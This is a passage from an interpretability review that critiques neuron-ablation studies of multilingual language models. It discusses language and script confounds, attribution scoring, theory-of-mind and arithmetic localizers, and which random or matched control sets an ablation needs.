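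| CRANE's Vietnamese neurons | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| CRANE's Chinese neurons | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| LAPE's Chinese neurons | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Random neurons, control for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Le and Li's Vietnamese neurons look convincingly language-specific, since ablating them hurts performance in Vietnamese most. Their Chinese neurons look less so, because ablating them lowered performance in Chinese by 1.6 points, while ablating random neurons lowered it by 3.0. Le and Li write that their method beat the random baseline in every setting, but their specificity score for Chinese is 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the random set.

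Each language also has a different benchmark. MMLU, used for English, and C-Eval, used for Chinese, are mostly exam questions, while Belebele, used for Vietnamese, tests reading comprehension. The neurons that mattered for Vietnamese might therefore matter for reading comprehension in any language. This would be easy to check, because Belebele also exists in English and Chinese.

Namazifard and Galke's study of culture neurons has the same problem. Ablating the "pure" culture neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had about 76% of the effect of ablating all the culture neurons, while ablating the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. But the test texts for each culture were in the associated language, so a neuron that helps with German would also seem to be a German culture neuron.

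*Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (2026) tested a grammatical concept in two languages, though it removed directions in the model's internal state instead of neurons. The English word *any* often needs a negation, so "she didn't buy anything" is fine but "she bought anything" is odd. Chinese question words such as 什么 ("what") can also mean "anything" after a negation. The study found a direction for this effect of negation in English. Removing it weakened the English effect more than removing random directions did in all 11 models, but weakened the Mandarin effect in only 4. An English-only test would have missed this difference. The difference doesn't mean that the models handle the two languages separately. By criteria fixed in advance, two models had separate signals for the two languages, one had a shared signal, one was a partial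 case and seven fitted none of these descriptions.

### Chinese and English neurons in 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen ran ablations on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 32 of their 44 English–Chinese sentence pairs to choose neurons and the other 12 to measure the damage by next-token loss, the average surprisal per token.

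They scored neurons by *gradient×activation attribution*, a quick estimate of what ablating each neuron would do. Let $\ell$ be the model's loss. The gradient $\partial \ell / \partial a_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes as neuron $j$'s activation changes. Setting the neuron to zero changes its activation by $-a_j$, so the loss changes by roughly

$$\ell(a_j = 0) - \ell(a_j) \approx -a_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j}$$

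The score is the average absolute value of this product. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons, whereas ablating the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would take 458,752 runs. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, so it can be wrong if the effect levels off or if other neurons compensate. Because of the absolute value, it also gives a high score to neurons whose removal would improve the model's predictions.

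Wu, Zhao and Chen call a set of neurons selective if ablating it raises the loss more in its own language than in the other. The table shows the difference between the two rises for some of the models:

| Model | Chinese neurons | English neurons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.1 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
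| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt performance in Chinese significantly more than in English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons hurt performance in English significantly more than in Chinese in only five. The interaction between the language of the neurons and the language of the test, which is the sum of these two differences, was significantly positive in all 17.

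The English neurons may look weak because ablation harms Chinese more than English in some models, whichever set is ablated. Suppose each set has a selective effect $s$ on its own language, and ablating either set also raises the loss on Chinese by $g$ more than on English. The Chinese neurons would then show a difference of $s + g$ and the English neurons $s - g$. Solving for Llama-3.1-70B gives $s = 2.3$ and $g = 6.5$, so its English neurons could be fairly selective even though ablating them hurts Chinese more.

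By this calculation, $g$ is between −0.5 and 1.5 in the seven Qwen models and between 2.2 and 6.5 in the other ten. The Chinese company Alibaba develops the Qwen models, which are strong in Chinese, so we would expect this pattern if fragility were the cause. The calculation assumes that both sets are equally selective, which we can't confirm from the data. Comparing with random neurons wouldn't settle the question either, because a random set rarely contains neurons this important.

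Wu, Zhao and Chen then ranked the neurons in nine of the models by how much more strongly they fire in one language than in the other. The Chinese neurons were now selective in seven of the nine, and so were the English ones. The two rankings differ because a neuron can fire strongly with little effect on the output, as two invented neurons show:

| | Activation on Chinese text | Gradient | Product |
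|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | 8 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Neuron Q | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Neuron P ranks higher than neuron Q by activation but lower by attribution. P might detect Chinese characters but hardly affect the next token. A concept search that ranks neurons by their mean difference in activation would therefore favour P and could miss Q.

These tests can't separate the Chinese language from its characters, and neither can *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026). It ablated English-, French- and Chinese-specific parameters in six models and measured how well each model still predicted people's brain activity. Ablating the English or French parameters affected predictions for both English and French participants more than for Chinese ones. The paper attributes this to the similarity between English and French,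 but the two languages also share a script.

### Numbers in digits and in words

A neuron that responds to "17" might represent the quantity or detect the characters. The comparison of digits and words described earlier helps to tell these apart, because "17" and "seventeen" have no characters in common. A neuron that only detects particular characters should not respond similarly to both.

In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, Wu, Zhao and Chen found that 73 to 83% of the number neurons had a correlation above 0.5 between the two formats. Random neurons also had fairly high correlations, so much of the agreement isn't specific to the number neurons. The difference between number neurons and random neurons was large in the Phi models but modest in Ministral-8B. In the Qwen models, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.64. Most of these families seem to have neurons that respond partly to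 the number itself, but the evidence for Qwen is weaker.

The same test would work for scripts. A researcher could record a neuron's response to forty concepts in Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic and correlate the two sets of responses. This would reverse Ait Hou and Hwa's approach of keeping the word and changing its meaning.

A neuron can pass the test and still have a script effect. If its activation for concept $k$ is $f(k)$ in Latin letters and $f(k) + b_s$ in Cyrillic, the correlation is 1 however large $b_s$ is. The neuron does distinguish the concepts, but a contrast with unequal scripts could still give it a badly wrong score. The correlation is therefore useful alongside a matched contrast but can't replace it.

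### Selectivity on new sentences

Wu, Zhao and Chen found that single neurons' selectivity for concepts such as Paris or Einstein fell from about 6 to about 2 on new sentences. A large drop is likely when a search tests many neurons on few sentences.

Suppose a researcher compares five sentences about Paris with ten neutral ones in Llama-3.1-8B, and none of the model's neurons responds to Paris. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest-scoring neuron would still have a Cohen's $d$ of about 4 by chance. That neuron's expected $d$ on new sentences would be zero.

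A neuron with a real preference for a concept may still have little control over the output. When Wu, Zhao and Chen held one of the most selective neurons at a set value, the text got worse but did not move toward the concept. Adding a direction built from the model's whole internal state did have that effect. For example, the Paris direction, added at moderate strength, put the Eiffel Tower into an everyday story.

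Only one of the four audited findings was consistent in all 17 models, namely that a linear model could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the language model's internal state. This test doesn't require choosing neurons or intervening on the model, the two steps where the other results depended on the method.

### Localizers for theory of mind and arithmetic

Contrasts can also select the wrong units when every text is in English. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested localizers for theory of mind and mathematics in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The localizer for *theory of mind*, the capacity to work out what other people believe, compared ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph.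 The mathematics localizer compared 100 sums with numbers from 100 to 200 to 100 sums with numbers from 1 to 20.

For each localizer, they ranked the coordinates of every layer's output by Welch's $t$ and set the top 1% to zero. They then did the same with the bottom 1% and with 15 random sets. If a localizer worked, ablating its top units should have caused the largest drops on benchmarks for the ability that localizer targeted.

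Ablating the top units did not cause significantly larger drops than ablating the control sets. On the MATH benchmark, ablating the bottom units caused a significantly larger drop than ablating the top or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the mathematics units caused a larger drop than ablating the theory-of-mind units.

The bottom units are the ones with the lowest $t$, although the paper describes them as the least activated. They are more active on the control texts, so they aren't a neutral baseline. In the mathematics localizer, they respond more to sums with small numbers, and a model may well need them for the MATH benchmark.

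In both localizers, the two sets of stimuli also differ in more than the intended ability. The photograph stories have no human characters, so a unit that responds to people would look like a theory-of-mind unit. The harder sums contain longer numbers, so a unit that responds to length would look like a mathematics unit. With only ten stories in each group, 1% of units would have a $t$ above about 2.6 by chance, even if none responded to the difference.

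Jamaa and colleagues show that a high contrast score is weak evidence that the intended ability depends on a unit, even when the contrast involves no script difference. Removing a script confound therefore improves a contrast but isn't enough to establish that dependence. Their results don't measure how common script confounds are, because they didn't study script and their units are not MLP neurons.

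*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) improved on this design by using 100 new stories per condition, 20 models and a more neutral control set, made up of the units with $t$ closest to zero. In one of its localizers, both groups contain the same stories and differ only in the question, which is about what a player believes in one group and how much money the player has in the other.

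In this study, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on a log-odds scale, or about 6 percentage points for a model that gets 60% right. This drop was only 0.06 larger than the one from ablating the control units, so about three quarters of it was not specific to the selected units. Ablating the selected units also hurt the models' object tracking by about as much, so these units may help with following a story in general.

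Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried ranking units by their lowest $t$ across several contrasts, which is similar to the sign-agreement check but stricter. This changed between a third and a half of the selected units but had no clear effect on the ablation results.

### What to compare an ablation with

Ablation shows whether a model uses a set of neurons in a particular test, but not what they represent. For example, a neuron that detects a written character and one that represents deception can both be necessary for the same answer.

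Ablating units tied to particular tokens can have large effects. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired SAE features tied to a single token with other features that were about equally active at the same positions in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the single-token features did more damage, even among the least active quarter. A large ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a unit represents something abstract. A small effect is also hard to interpret, since other neurons may serve the same function.

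Each alternative explanation for a drop in accuracy requires its own comparison:

| Neurons to ablate for comparison | Explanation tested |
|---|---|
| Random neurons, as many from each layer | Removing that many neurons causes the damage, whatever they do |
| Other neurons with equally strong activations | The damage comes from removing strong activations |
| Neurons chosen for a different concept in the same way | The method picks neurons that the model needs for everything |
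| Neurons chosen by comparing ordinary Chinese and English texts | The damage comes from losing Chinese |

Even a comparison as simple as damaging random units can change the conclusion of an ablation study. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged units in models to imitate the naming errors of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Damaging random units matched the patients' overall errors as well as damaging units chosen by a localizer did.

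Comparing the chosen neurons with one random set isn't enough, because a few neurons matter far more than the rest. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identified "keystone neurons" whose removal makes a model collapse, while removing random neurons from the same parts of the model did limited damage. If the random set happened to include such a neuron, the chosen neurons would look unimportant by comparison. Wilam used 200 random sets for each programming construct, and a few sets caused far more damage than the others.

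The value that replaces a neuron's activation matters too. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions whether they used zero or the neuron's average, but the choice could matter more when texts differ in script. Suppose a neuron's activation is $b_0 + b_c\,C + b_s\,S$ and half of the Chinese texts contain the concept. Its average over the Chinese texts is

$$b_0 + b_s + \tfrac{1}{2}b_c$$

Replacing a neuron's activation on every Chinese text with its average on Chinese text removes its information about the concept but keeps its response to the script. A neuron that responded only to script would stay the same, so replacing the activations of a whole list of them would do no harm. Real neurons vary from one character to the next, and averaging would erase that variation too, so the comparison with language neurons in the table would still be necessary. If ablating the language neurons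 harms the deception task in Chinese as much as ablating the supposed deception neurons does, the ablation provides no evidence that the model has deception neurons.
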